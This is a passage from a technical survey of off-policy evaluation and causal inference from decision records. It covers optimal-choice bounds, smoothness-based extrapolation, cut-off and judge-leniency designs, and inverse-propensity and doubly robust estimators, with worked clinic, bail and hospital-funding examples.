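The optimal-choice bounds can never contradict each other on a record of successes and failures like this one, so any such record is compatible with an optimal chooser. To test the assumption of optimal choice, the analyst needs a variable that affects the outcome of one option but not the other.

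Suppose a clinic treats similar patients every month, and one month it receives a weak batch of drug 1. In a normal month, 65% of all patients take drug 2 and recover, so drug 2 would cure at least 65% if everyone took it. In the month with the weak batch, only 50% of patients recover. The doctors could have cured at least 65% by giving everyone drug 2, so they weren't choosing the best option that month, perhaps because nobody had told them about the batch. In Mourifié and colleagues' terms, the bounds have crossed, because the lower bound on drug 2's cure rate from the normal month (65%) exceeds the upper bound from the month with the weak batch (50%).

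Mourifié and colleagues applied their methods to the choice between STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and other degrees in Canada. They used a national survey of people who graduated in 2009–10, with a follow-up in 2013, and kept 7,037 citizens who had at least a bachelor's degree and were in the labour market. About one in three men had taken a STEM degree, compared with one in seven women. The main outcomes were whether the graduate had a permanent job and whether the job was related to their studies.

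The authors first bounded the effects without assuming that students chose optimally. They narrowed these bounds by using the father's education as an instrument, a variable that influences the choice but affects the outcome only through that choice. They could then compare the bounds with students' actual choices. If students cared only about getting the job and had perfect foresight, everyone who needed a STEM degree to get it would have taken one, so the share of such people could not exceed the share with STEM degrees.

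Men's choices were mostly consistent with choosing the best option. Among men with a master's degree or doctorate in Ontario, STEM raised the chance of a permanent job by at least 8 percentage points. Men with substantial student debt who took postgraduate STEM degrees had a better chance of a permanent job than they would have had with another degree, but the data did not establish this for men without government student debt. That fits the idea that students who are short of money choose with jobs in mind. A related check tested whether success rates varied with the father's education, which they should not, and it failed only for men with bachelor's degrees from the western provinces.

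For women with bachelor's degrees in the Atlantic and western provinces, the test rejected the model because those who would have achieved the job outcome only with a STEM degree outnumbered those who had taken one. When STEM excluded the physical and life sciences, the test rejected the model in every province. The paper concludes that many students chose non-STEM degrees for reasons other than job prospects.

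The rejection has other possible explanations. The father's education might help graduates find jobs through family contacts, in which case it isn't a valid instrument. Students might also have chosen optimally without perfect foresight. If a STEM degree gave every student a 49% chance of a permanent job and other degrees gave a 50% chance, nobody who cared only about jobs would choose STEM. But if the two chances were independent, about a quarter of these students would have got a permanent job only with a STEM degree. The result for men in debt is less vulnerable to this objection because it concerns an average gain.

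### Extrapolating from similar cases

Knowing that the chooser took the best option gives an upper bound on the value of the option not taken, but no lower bound. Similar cases can provide a lower bound if the chooser took that option in some contexts and never in others. Suppose a clinic gives drug 2 to patients aged 60 or younger and drug 1 to everyone older, and 80% of its 60-year-olds recover. If the recovery rate on drug 2 changes by at most one percentage point per year of age, between 70% and 90% of 70-year-olds would recover on it.

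Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, turn this idea into a general method for estimating the value of a new rule. They split the value into two parts. Where the logging policy sometimes took the option in question, they weight the recorded outcomes by propensity as usual. Where it never did, they assume that the average outcome $\mu(x)$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between contexts. If $x_j$ are the contexts in which the record does contain the option, and $d$ is the distance, then

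$$\max_j\{\mu(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\} \;\le\; \mu(x) \;\le\; \min_j\{\mu(x_j)+L\,d(x,x_j)\}.$$

Two contexts without data never tighten each other's bounds, because the path from a known context to an unknown one is never shorter through a third context than it is directly. The analyst can therefore compute each bound with this formula instead of solving a large optimisation problem. As $L$ grows, the bounds widen until they become the no-assumption bounds.

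Khan and colleagues tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random. They kept only the visits that fitted a more selective rule, under which users with a low value of one trait saw only articles expected to do well. They then estimated the click rate under less selective rules. In the hardest case, the selective record lacked overlap for 16.8% of visits. Extending a fitted model to the visits without overlap overestimated the click rate. With $L=1$, the method's interval was 73.5% narrower than the no-assumption interval in the hardest case, and 91.5% narrower when 4.3% of visits lacked overlap. At larger values of $L$, the intervals consistently overlapped with the confidence intervals from the random data.

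$L$ is hard to choose. The record can show that a value is too small. In a second experiment, on a dataset about yeast, the intervals with $L=2$ contained the true value (with a tolerance of 0.01) in 86% of samples of 5,000 cases, but in only 9.5% of samples of 10,000. In most of the larger samples, the fitted outcomes changed faster than $L=2$ allows, so no valid interval existed. With $L=5$, the intervals contained the true value in 98% of samples of 10,000, but two cases that differed by at least 0.2 in a single trait placed no limits on each other.

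The record can't show that a value of $L$ is large enough, because outcomes may change faster in the gap than anywhere else. Khan and colleagues suggest starting from the decision instead. For example, a site might be willing to adopt one of the Yahoo rules only if its click rate were at least 4.5%. The bounds guarantee that rate for any $L$ up to 0.5, and people who know the site can judge whether 0.5 is plausible.

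Extrapolating from an optimal chooser's records requires extra caution. Doctors may stop using a drug at age 60 because a side effect becomes common then, in which case recovery does not change smoothly at the age where the analyst starts to extrapolate. The method also assumes there is no confounding, an assumption the optimal-choice bounds do not need.

When both assumptions are credible, they limit drug 2's cure rate from above and below. If 74% of the 70-year-olds recover on drug 1, optimality means that drug 2 would cure at most 74% of them, and smoothness means that it would cure at least 70%. Drug 1's advantage at that age is therefore between 0 and 4 points. If only 65% recover on drug 1, no cure rate for drug 2 satisfies both assumptions. Either recovery on drug 2 falls by more than a point a year, or the doctors are not choosing the drug that cures more people.

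### Improving a fixed rule safely

When only 65% recover, an analyst who trusts the smoothness assumption can recommend drug 2 for the 70-year-olds, because it would cure 70% of them even in the worst case. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) builds a method on this comparison. For every decision that departs from the existing rule, the method assumes the worst outcome compatible with the data and the analyst's assumptions, and it then chooses the rule with the best worst-case value. The value of the existing rule is known from the record, so with unlimited data and correct assumptions the new rule can't do worse. Where no change is certain to help, the method keeps the existing decision.

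The method is useful when the existing rule may be imperfect, as with eligibility thresholds that officials set years ago. An analyst who believes the rule is optimal does not need the method, because no rule based on the same information could do better.

In a numerical example, the existing rule takes action 1 only when a score is at least 10, although the action would help at every score. The safe rule lowers the threshold to 4 and raises the average outcome by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule. The safe rule gains less because it does not take action 1 at scores below 4. Those scores are so far from the recorded uses of action 1 that the action's worst-case outcome there is below the known outcome of the other action.

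The main application is the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring system that helps judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decide whether to release people before trial. Part of it gives points for factors such as a violent current charge and previous convictions, and flags anyone with 4 or more points as having a raised risk of committing a violent crime. A field experiment with 1,891 cases randomized whether the judge saw the assessment, and the judge saw it in 948 of them. The flag always followed the 4-point rule, so the judge never saw an assessment that flagged someone with 3 points or left someone with 5 unflagged.

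The experiment made it possible to estimate the effect of showing the assessment at each points total, and to extrapolate these effects instead of the crime rates. The limit on how fast an effect could change was three times the largest jump between neighbouring totals. This came to 0.047 per point without the flag, but 1.3 per point with it. An effect on a probability can't be larger than 1 in either direction, so a limit of 1.3 per point rules out almost nothing. The data were therefore informative about removing flags from people above the threshold but not about adding flags below it.

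The recommendation depends on how costly a new violent crime is compared with a flag. If it is between 1 and 11 times as costly, the safe rule raises the threshold from 4 points to 6, which would remove 95% of the flags. If it is 11 times as costly or more, the rule stays as it is. The case for raising the threshold rests largely on the cost the paper assigns to flags, because the effects of flags are too uncertain to show that they are useless.

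The other results supported even less change. When the points for each factor could vary, the safe rule was the same as the original once a violent crime counted as at least five times as bad as a flag. When the harm was assigned to the judge's decision to demand cash bail instead of to the flag, the analysis found no change that was safe after allowing for statistical error. A separate table that recommends bail or release also barely changed.

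The guarantee also reduces precision somewhat. Khan and colleagues compared their own method with that of Ben-Michael and colleagues on the yeast data, and found that the latter's intervals were about one and a half times as wide. Those intervals allow for error in every context at once, which protects someone searching through many rules but is unnecessary for evaluating a single rule.

### If the chooser is mistaken or wants something else

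The optimal-choice bounds don't require the chooser to be right every time. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) considers people who know things about themselves that a planner doesn't, but who pick the better of two treatments only with some probability $q$. The planner should impose a single treatment if $q$ is low enough. If the doctors at the second clinic pick the better drug for each patient with probability $q$, they cure $45+30q$ per cent of patients, compared with 60% if everyone gets the same drug. Letting the doctors choose therefore cures more patients when $q$ is above one half. The average gain among patients on each drug is $30(2q-1)$ points, which is also positive when $q$ is above one half. At this clinic, the bounds therefore hold even if the doctors are wrong about 40% of patients.

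Scattered mistakes like these partly cancel out, but a false belief that all the doctors share does not. In World Q, every doctor wrongly believes that drug 1 is better for type A. The record then limits only what the doctors could have believed about drug 2, not what the drug does. To allow for such errors, an analyst can assume that the option not taken was better by at most $\delta$ on average in each group. The bounds in the worked example then widen to $-0.20-0.6\delta$ and $0.48+0.4\delta$, as long as $\delta$ is small enough that no average goes above 1. When everyone was treated, the lower bound becomes $-\delta$, so allowing for even a small error leaves the sign of the effect uncertain.

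A chooser may also know exactly what the options do but want something besides the recorded outcome. *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions* (Kim, 2018) describes an extended Roy model in which people take the treatment only if its benefit is at least as large as a non-monetary burden $c$. The benefit is then at least $c$ for those who took the treatment and at most $c$ for those who didn't. If the treatment has advantages outside the record, such as being cheaper for the clinic, $c$ is negative. The table shows how these possibilities change the two intervals from the worked example.

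| Assumption about the chooser | Effect if 60% were treated | Effect if everyone was treated |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.32 to 0.68 | −0.20 to 0.80 |
| Optimal for the recorded outcome | −0.20 to 0.48 | 0 to 0.80 |
| Wrong by up to 0.1 on average in each group | −0.26 to 0.52 | −0.10 to 0.80 |
| Treats only if the gain is at least 0.1 | −0.14 to 0.52 | 0.10 to 0.80 |
| Treats unless the loss is more than 0.1 | −0.26 to 0.44 | −0.10 to 0.80 |

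The record can be more informative when the analyst knows $c$, the smallest gain that would justify the treatment. If a treatment is so painful that doctors would use it only for a gain of at least 0.1, and they use it on everyone, its average effect is at least 0.1. The analyst must know $c$ from somewhere other than the record of choices. If $c$ could be anything, the choices place no limit on the effect, as in the first row of the table.

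## Finding variation already in the record

The bounds so far use assumptions to fill in outcomes missing from the record. Sometimes the record also contains a better comparison. Two nearly identical cases can receive different treatments under a fixed rule, and costs, staff and the rule itself can change while the cases stay the same. Each source of variation requires its own assumptions and identifies an effect only for the cases whose treatment it changes.

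### Cut-offs and ties

Suppose a clinic gives drug 2 to patients under 60 and drug 1 to everyone else. There is no overlap at any age, but patients just short of 60 resemble patients who have just turned 60. A regression discontinuity design compares these two groups. If the average potential outcomes change smoothly with age, the jump in recovery at the cut-off is the difference between the drugs for 60-year-olds:

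$$\lim_{x\downarrow 60}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow 60}E[Y\mid X=x]=E[Y(1)-Y(2)\mid X=60].$$

The comparison is misleading if something else also changes at 60, such as the price of a prescription, or if people can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. People can't change their date of birth, but an applicant for a benefit may be able to report a slightly lower income to qualify.

Fixed rules are common in public policy, partly because officials want transparency. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the examples of eligibility for US food assistance and for permanent residency in Canada. This comparison needs cases close to the cutoff on both sides, which not every fixed rule provides. The violence flag in the Public Safety Assessment, for example, depends on a whole number of points, so nobody is just below the cutoff of 4, and the analyst has to extrapolate across a full point.

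Applicants who tie under a decision rule can also be compared. When a school has more applicants of equal priority than places, a lottery number or another tie-breaker decides who gets in. Comparing the tied applicants who got in with those who did not identifies the school's effect on them, provided that the tie-breaker has no effect of its own. The general method in *Algorithm is Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) covers such admissions systems.

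The method is most useful when a rule combines several inputs, so that the cut-off is a surface instead of a single point. It works for any rule the analyst can run on new inputs. For each case, a computer draws many imaginary cases within a small distance $\delta$ of the real one, runs the rule on each, and averages the recommendations. Narita and Yata call this average the approximate propensity score. Under a fixed rule, it is 0 or 1 for cases far from the cut-off and between 0 and 1 for cases near it. With the age rule and a distance of two years, the share of imaginary cases that would get drug 1 is $\tfrac12+(\text{age}-60)/4$, which is 0.25 at age 59 and 0.75 at age 61.

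The analyst drops every case with a score of 0 or 1 and fits a regression that includes the score. With a single input, this amounts to fitting two parallel lines, one on each side of the cut-off, and measuring the gap between them. People don't always follow a recommendation, so the method uses the recommendation as an instrument. It divides the recommendation's estimated effect on the outcome by its estimated effect on treatment.

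For this to work, the recommendation must affect the outcome only through treatment, and average outcomes must change smoothly across the cut-off. The recommendation must also lead some people to take the treatment and nobody to avoid it. The result is an average effect for the people along the whole cut-off surface whose treatment follows the recommendation.

The choice of $\delta$ strongly affects the estimates. Narita and Yata simulated 10,000 people with 100 characteristics each. A machine-learning rule made the recommendation for 99% of them and a coin toss for the other 1%. When effects varied between people, the true effect was 0.56, and an analysis of the coin-toss cases alone had a typical error of 0.40. Adding the cases near the cut-off with $\delta=0.1$ reduced the error to 0.17. With $\delta=1$, the estimates were steadier but biased, and the 95% confidence intervals contained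 the true effect in only 37% of runs.

### Hospital funding in the pandemic

In 2020, the US government used a fixed rule to share out $10 billion of COVID-19 relief under the CARES Act. A hospital qualified if it scored at least 20.2% on a measure of how many low-income patients it treated, provided at least $25,000 of unpaid care per bed, and had a profit margin of 3% or less. Eligibility raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. Narita and Yata asked whether the money let hospitals treat more patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19. Their main outcome was the number of these patients in hospital beds, summed over the seven days from 31 July 2020.

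| Method | Extra patients per $1 million | 95% interval | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw regression on funding | 5.58 | 4.2 to 6.9 | 3,532 |
| Regression controlling for the three criteria | 3.25 | 1.5 to 5.0 | 3,532 |
| Eligibility as instrument, no controls | 2.77 | 1.6 to 3.9 | 3,532 |
| Narita and Yata's method, $\delta=0.05$ | −3.10 | −12.9 to 6.7 | 392 |
| Narita and Yata's method, $\delta=0.1$ | −2.91 | −9.9 to 4.1 | 719 |
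| Narita and Yata's method, $\delta=0.25$ | 0.15 | −3.0 to 3.3 | 1,389 |

Narita and Yata conclude that the funding had little or no effect, and that the naive estimates are positive because the money went to hospitals that had more COVID-19 patients anyway. The adjusted estimates are too imprecise to confirm or rule out this conclusion. At the five smallest distances tried, from 0.01 to 0.1, every interval includes 2.77 and 3.25, and three of the five include 5.58. Larger distances give narrower intervals, but at those distances the eligible and ineligible hospitals differ in profit margin and other respects.

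The check that the hospitals were comparable is also imprecise. Eligible hospitals had 454 more full-time staff than ineligible ones. With $\delta=0.05$ the adjusted gap was only 38, but its standard error was 668, so the check could easily have missed a gap as large as the original one.

### What an optimal cut-off can reveal

Nobody designed the funding rule to maximise the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital, so the jump at its cut-off could have been any size. An optimal chooser's cut-off allows only one answer. Let $\tau(x)$ be the average effect of treatment on cases with score $x$, and suppose it rises smoothly with $x$. Let $c$ be the cost of treating a case, in the same units as the outcome. The chooser treats a case when $\tau(x)>c$, so the cut-off $x^*$ is the score at which the effect exactly equals the cost. The jump in outcomes measures the effect at that score:

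$$\text{jump}=\tau(x^*)=c.$$

Suppose the effect equals the score $x$, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and treatment costs 0.1. The chooser treats 90% of cases, and the average effect on them is 0.55, but the jump at the cut-off is only 0.1. If treatment were free, the jump would be zero, and an analyst who generalised from it would conclude that the treatment does nothing. Narita and Yata's examples include a rule that recommends treatment to everyone whose predicted effect is not negative. If its predictions are accurate and vary smoothly, the effect is zero along the whole cut-off.

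The jump is more useful as a test of the chooser. If the cost is 0.1 and the jump is 0.3, treating the cases just below the cut-off would bring a net gain of about 0.2 each, so the chooser is treating too few. If the analyst doesn't know the cost but trusts the chooser, they can infer the cost from the jump, but they learn nothing about cases further from the cut-off. The same is true of ties, unless the chooser has misjudged the options, as the doctors at the first clinic did for type B.

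This limit applies only to what the chooser was maximising. If doctors set an age cut-off to maximise recoveries, the jump in length of hospital stay at the cut-off can be any size, and it is a valid estimate of the drug's effect on length of stay at that age. If they weigh several outcomes against each other, optimality limits only the weighted total. Doctors who consider a serious side effect half as bad as a failure to recover might be indifferent about giving the drug at an age where it adds 5 recoveries and 10 serious side effects per 100 patients.

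### Shifts in cost or capacity

A change in cost moves the cut-off, so it affects cases other than those at the margin. Suppose that, in the same example, a price cut lowers the cost of treatment from 0.3 to 0.1. The share of cases treated rises from 70% to 90%, and the average outcome (before costs) rises by 0.04. The whole increase comes from the 20% of cases whose treatment changed, so the average effect on them is 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. If $Z$ is 1 after the price cut and 0 before it, then

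$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z=1]-E[Y\mid Z=0]}{E[D\mid Z=1]-E[D\mid Z=0]}=E[Y(1)-Y(0)\mid \text{treated only if }Z=1].$$

The price is an instrument, like the father's education in the Canadian study of degree choices. The price must affect the outcome only through treatment, the cases before and after the price cut must be alike, and the cut must not cause anyone to lose treatment.

For an optimal chooser, the answer must lie between the old cost of 0.3 and the new cost of 0.1, because the chooser already treated every case with an effect above 0.3 and still treats none with an effect below 0.1. A small change in cost therefore adds little to what can be learned from the costs themselves. Shortages can reveal more, as the table shows. The second row ends at a cost of 0.1, and every other row starts there.

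| Source of variation | Cases whose treatment differs | Average effect on them |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | Effect of 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | Effects from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 |
| Supply halves, and the chooser keeps it for the cases that benefit most | Effects from 0.1 to 0.55 | 0.325 |
| Supply halves, and cases get it in order of arrival | A random half of those normally treated | 0.55 |
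| Supply runs out | Everyone normally treated | 0.55 |

The fourth row assumes that arrival order is unrelated to benefit. A partial shortage is therefore more informative when the chooser has no time to ration the remaining supply well.

*Exploration Scavenging* (Langford, Strehl and Wortman, 2008) gives an example from online advertising. When an advertiser's budget runs out, the system has to show something else to people who would have seen that ad. Comparing results before and after works well if the same kinds of people visit at both times, but budgets may run out late in the day, when different people are browsing. A shortage of hospital beds raises another difficulty. Staff in a full hospital may have less time for every patient, so outcomes could get worse even for patients whose treatment didn't change.

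### Decision-makers with different thresholds

Different decision-makers can apply different cut-offs at the same time. The best-known examples come from bail hearings. When a judge jails a defendant until trial, the record can't show whether that person would have returned to court if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A model fitted to the released defendants may be wrong about those who were jailed, because the judges may have noticed something that is not in the file.

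When a court assigns cases to judges at random, the judges' caseloads differ only by chance. Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge each receive 1,000 cases. The strict judge releases 700 people, of whom 70 miss their court date. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss it. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 200 additional people account for the 110 additional missed dates, a rate of 55% among defendants on whom the judges disagree.

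Without that assumption, random assignment still narrows the bounds. The strict judge's cases alone imply that between 7% and 37% of people would miss court if the court released everyone. Adding the lenient judge's cases narrows the range to between 18% and 28% for both caseloads. The 55%, however, depends on the judges differing only in strictness. If the strict judge is also better at predicting who will return, the lenient judge would jail some people whom the strict judge would release, and the 55% would no longer describe any particular group.

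*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges in New York City to compare their decisions with an algorithm's. The method, called contraction, starts with the people whom lenient judges released. The algorithm then selects the riskiest of them for jail until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge. This avoids guessing missing outcomes, because the algorithm chooses only among people who were released. In the example above, it would jail 200 of the 900 people the lenient judge released. If 124 of those 200 had missed court, 56 missed dates would remain, compared with 70 for the strict judge at the same release rate.

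Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm also releases people the judges had jailed. Unlike contraction, the simulation requires estimating these people's outcomes from those of released defendants with similar files.

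A judge may also care about something other than the outcome studied, so a rule that improves that outcome doesn't prove the judge made a mistake. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that doesn't require knowing how a judge weighs the two kinds of error. A judge with accurate beliefs and a single threshold releases people whose risk is below it and jails the rest. No group of released defendants should then have a higher misconduct rate than the highest rate the data allow for a group of jailed ones. Releases by more lenient judges help bound the rate among the jailed.

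Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges in New York City made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The result depends on which characteristics may legitimately change a judge's threshold. If a judge is deliberately more lenient towards young defendants but the analyst assumes one threshold for all ages, the test may count that preference as a mistake.

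### Changes of rule over time

A single decision-maker can also change the rule. If a clinic gives type A patients drug 1 until June and drug 2 from July, the analyst can compare outcomes between the two halves of the year. This identifies the average effect on all type A patients, including those far from any cut-off, as long as the patients and the rest of their care stayed the same.

The reason for the switch matters, because an optimal chooser switches only when something else has changed. If the doctors switched because they had read a new trial, each drug worked as well after the switch as before, and the comparison is sound. If they switched because bacteria had become resistant to drug 1, the earlier results overstate how well drug 1 would work now. If they switched after a run of bad luck, drug 1's results are too low because they include that run.

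Langford and colleagues showed that a record can contain many cases of each option and still not reveal how well a new rule would do. In their example, the context is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the existing rule picks the option with the same number, and the new rule picks the other option. Each option appears in half the cases, but never in the context where the new rule would choose it. The same record could therefore arise whether the new rule would earn nothing or the maximum.

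Their method, exploration scavenging, avoids this problem by requiring that the choice of option not depend on the current context. The choice may depend on past results, and nobody needs to have used a random device. For each option $a$, the analyst takes the $T_a$ cases in which it occurred and averages their rewards $r_t$, counting a reward as zero if the new rule $h$ would have picked something else. The new rule's estimated value is the sum of these averages:

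$$\hat V(h)=\sum_a \frac{1}{T_a}\sum_{t:\,a_t=a} r_t\,1\{h(x_t)=a\}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and option $a$ was chosen in $T_a$ of the $T$ cases, then with 95% confidence the error is at most $\sum_a\sqrt{2\ln(2kT/0.05)/T_a}$, where $k$ is the number of options. For 10,000 cases split evenly between two options, this limit is 0.15. If one option was chosen only 100 times, the limit is 0.57, of which 0.52 comes from the rare option.

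The method does not apply directly to an optimal chooser's decisions, because they depend on the context. But it can be used if the chooser rotated among several rules at times unrelated to the cases, with the analyst treating each rule as an option. Suppose that in World Q the first clinic had alternated each week between "drug 1 for type A, drug 2 for type B" and the reverse. These rules cure 74% and 78% of patients. The record would include patients of both types on each drug, so the analyst could also evaluate "drug 2 for everyone", which cures 86%, even though the clinic never used it.

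Langford and colleagues also tried their approach on about 20 million records from Yahoo's advertising system, which broke the main assumption because it chose ads to suit the page. They estimated how often people click on an ad in second position compared with the first. Raw click rates gave a ratio of 51%, which was too low because Yahoo tended to put its better ads first. Comparing the same ads in both positions gave 61%. They then predicted that sorting each page's ads by past click rate would bring 8.6% more clicks. However, the same method predicted 1.6% more clicks from a random order. Shuffling probably wouldn't beat Yahoo's own ranking, so part of both gains may be error.

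*Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data* (Strehl, Langford and Kakade, 2010) extended the idea to changing rules that depend on context. Suppose a search engine always shows ad $a$ for a given search on Monday and ad $b$ on Tuesday. If the two days have equal traffic from the same population, the analyst can treat the choice of ad as a coin toss. The method estimates each ad's propensity over the whole period, then divides each outcome by that propensity or by a chosen threshold, whichever is larger. With a threshold of 0.05, an outcome with a propensity of 0.01 gets a weight of 20 instead of 100.

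When rewards are never negative and the propensities are accurate, the threshold can only make the expected estimate too low. A rule that relies on options missing from the record will therefore look worse than it is. The proof assumes that the rules did not depend on the data used to evaluate them, so it doesn't cover the clinic that switched after a run of bad luck.

### Results from other sites

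Another clinic may have used an option that this one never tried. Two clinics that always choose the best option would make the same choices, except in ties, if they had the same patients, costs and knowledge, so the analyst has to find out why their choices differ. The other clinic's results can be useful if the reason is a different contract with a supplier, but they will not carry over if it uses drug 2 because the drug works better on the patients there.

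*Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito, 2025) proposes a method that allows for some differences between sites. The method groups similar sites, for example by their average outcomes, and fits a model to the data from the site of interest. It then uses results from the whole group to correct the model's predictions. Suppose the model predicts that drug 2 would cure 60% of patients at the site of interest. If the drug's cure rate at the other sites in the group was 15 percentage points higher than the model predicted for them, the method raises the estimate to 75%.

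At least one site in the group must have used the drug on comparable patients. Natsubori and colleagues show that the remaining bias is the difference between the model's average error across the group and its error at the site of interest. So the 75% estimate is correct only if the model's prediction is also 15 points too low for the clinic's own patients. The analyst can't check this, because none of those patients took drug 2.

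### When users supply the randomness

Sometimes the decision never varies, but people respond to it unpredictably. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) considers websites that always show the same kind of customer the same ranked list. Propensity weights can't evaluate a different ranking from such a log, because that ranking has a propensity of zero. But customers sometimes click on items lower on the list, so the log records what they do after clicking on those items.

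The method weights each outcome by the probability of a click under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. In an example from the paper, the site always lists three items in the same order, and customers click on them with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. A new policy that varies the order would change these to 0.55, 0.39 and 0.48. A purchase of the third item therefore gets a weight of 0.48/0.2 = 2.4. If clicks on the three items lead to average spending of $10, $20 and $30, the old policy earns $24.00 per visit and the new one would earn $27.70.

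Every item that customers might click under the new policy must have had some chance of a click under the old one, which excludes items that never appeared on the list. Spending after a click must also not depend on the ranking. This assumption could fail if people who scroll down to the third item are more determined to buy than people who click the first thing they see.

The new click probabilities are also predictions. If the site has never put the third item first for this kind of customer, the analyst needs a model of how position affects clicks. Tanaka and colleagues show that the bias depends on errors in the ratio of the two probabilities, so a model that overstates both by 10% adds no bias. The method doesn't work on the clinic's record, because a patient who gets drug 1 has no chance of picking drug 2 from further down a list.

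## Randomising some decisions: how much, where and at what cost

The first clinic could find out what drug 2 does for type A patients by giving it to a few of them at random. Suppose a computer switches each type A patient to drug 2 with a probability of 5%, so that about 30 of the 600 get it. In World P about 15 of the 30 would recover, and in World Q about 27. Chance would rarely hide a difference that large, so the clinic could probably tell which world it is in, which it couldn't do from the records of even 600 million patients on drug 1. Compared with keeping the 30 on drug 1, about 6 fewer of them would recover in World P and about 6 more in World Q.

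Exploration means taking an option for the information it brings rather than because it currently looks best. An optimal chooser who cares only about the case at hand never explores.

### Setting up the deviations

The decision-maker first lists the contexts in which they are willing to deviate and the options they would accept in each. A clinic, for instance, would leave out patients who are allergic to drug 2. They then set a probability for every option in every listed context and use a random number generator to choose. For each decision, they must record the context, the option chosen, the outcome and that option's probability at the time.

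People easily forget to record the probability with which each option was chosen, and it is hard to reconstruct later. Suppose a shop randomly switches 2% of 50,000 decisions to an alternative in January and 10% of 50,000 in February, and the alternative succeeds 8% of the time in January and 12% in February. Its average success rate across the two months is 10%. Pooling all 6,000 switched decisions gives 680 successes, or 11.3%, because five sixths of those decisions were made in February, when the alternative did better. An analyst who has the probabilities can correct for this.

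Randomising provides overlap for the listed options. It also rules out confounding, because the generator uses only information in the record. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) point out in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the designer gets unconfoundedness by construction. Consistency still needs an argument, because a user's outcome can also depend on the options other users get. On a social network, for example, what one user sees can change what another user does.

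If staff can overrule the random assignment, the record should include both the assigned option and the one they took, so that the analyst can compare cases by assignment and use the assignment as an instrument for the option taken.

### From the record to an estimate

Let $p_d(x)$ be the recorded probability of option $d$ in context $x$, and let $\pi_d(x)$ be the probability that a new rule would take it. The inverse-propensity estimate of the new rule's value weights each outcome by the ratio of the two:

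$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi_{D_i}(X_i)}{p_{D_i}(X_i)}\,Y_i.$$

*Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952. If there is overlap for every option the new rule might take, the estimator is unbiased for the same reason as the single-drug version at the first clinic. In context $x$, option $d$ is chosen with probability $p_d(x)$. This cancels the $p_d(x)$ in the weight and leaves $\sum_d \pi_d(x)\,E[Y(d)\mid X=x]$, the new rule's value in that context.

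In the shop's record, each of the 80 January successes has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50, and each of the 600 February successes has a weight of 10. The weighted total is 80 × 50 + 600 × 10 = 10,000, which divided by 100,000 decisions gives the correct 10%. At the clinic, the analyst can now estimate the value of the rule "drug 2 for everyone". Each type A recovery on drug 2 has a weight of 20, and each type B recovery a weight of 4, if the pharmacy story is true. The estimate is (15 × 20 + 80 × 4)/1,000 = 62% in World P and (27 × 20 + 80 × 4)/1,000 = 86% in World Q, which are the true values.

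Large weights make the estimate erratic, since one extra recovery among the 30 switched patients moves it by 2 percentage points. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) notes that the variance is often large when the old and new rules differ a lot, and proposes combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. If $m_d(x)$ is the model's prediction for option $d$ in context $x$, the doubly robust estimate is

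$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_d \pi_d(X_i)\,m_d(X_i)+\frac{\pi_{D_i}(X_i)}{p_{D_i}(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-m_{D_i}(X_i)\bigr)\right].$$

The estimate starts from the model's prediction for the new rule and adds the model's weighted errors on the recorded cases. Suppose drug 2 cures 80% of type B patients, and a model trained on them predicts the same rate for type A. In World P, the model predicts 24 recoveries among the 30 switched patients, but only 15 recover. Each of the 9 missing recoveries counts 20 times, which makes 180 among 600 patients, so the correction lowers the prediction by 30 percentage points, to the true 50%.

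That works because the propensities are right. If they are wrong but the model is right, the errors $Y_i-m_{D_i}(X_i)$ average zero in every context however they are weighted, so the estimate is still unbiased. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) traces this either-or property to statistical work on incomplete data from the 1970s and 1990s. A decision-maker who set the propensities knows them, so the model can't bias the estimate and is needed only to reduce noise.

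### What precision costs

Suppose a site makes 100,000 decisions and switches 2% of them to an alternative that succeeds about 10% of the time. From those 2,000 decisions, the site can estimate the alternative's success rate with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/2{,}000}=0.0067$. If the usual option succeeds 12% of the time, the gap is 0.02 and the site loses about 40 successes by switching.

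Now let $n$ be the number of switched decisions, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the outcome and $\Delta$ the gap. The squared standard error is $\sigma^2/n$, the loss is $n\Delta$, and their product is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times n\Delta=\sigma^2\Delta.$$

The variance of the estimate multiplied by the total regret does not depend on the number of switched decisions. In the example the product is always 0.09 × 0.02 = 0.0018, so a given level of precision always requires the same regret. Halving the standard error takes 8,000 switched decisions and loses 160 successes.

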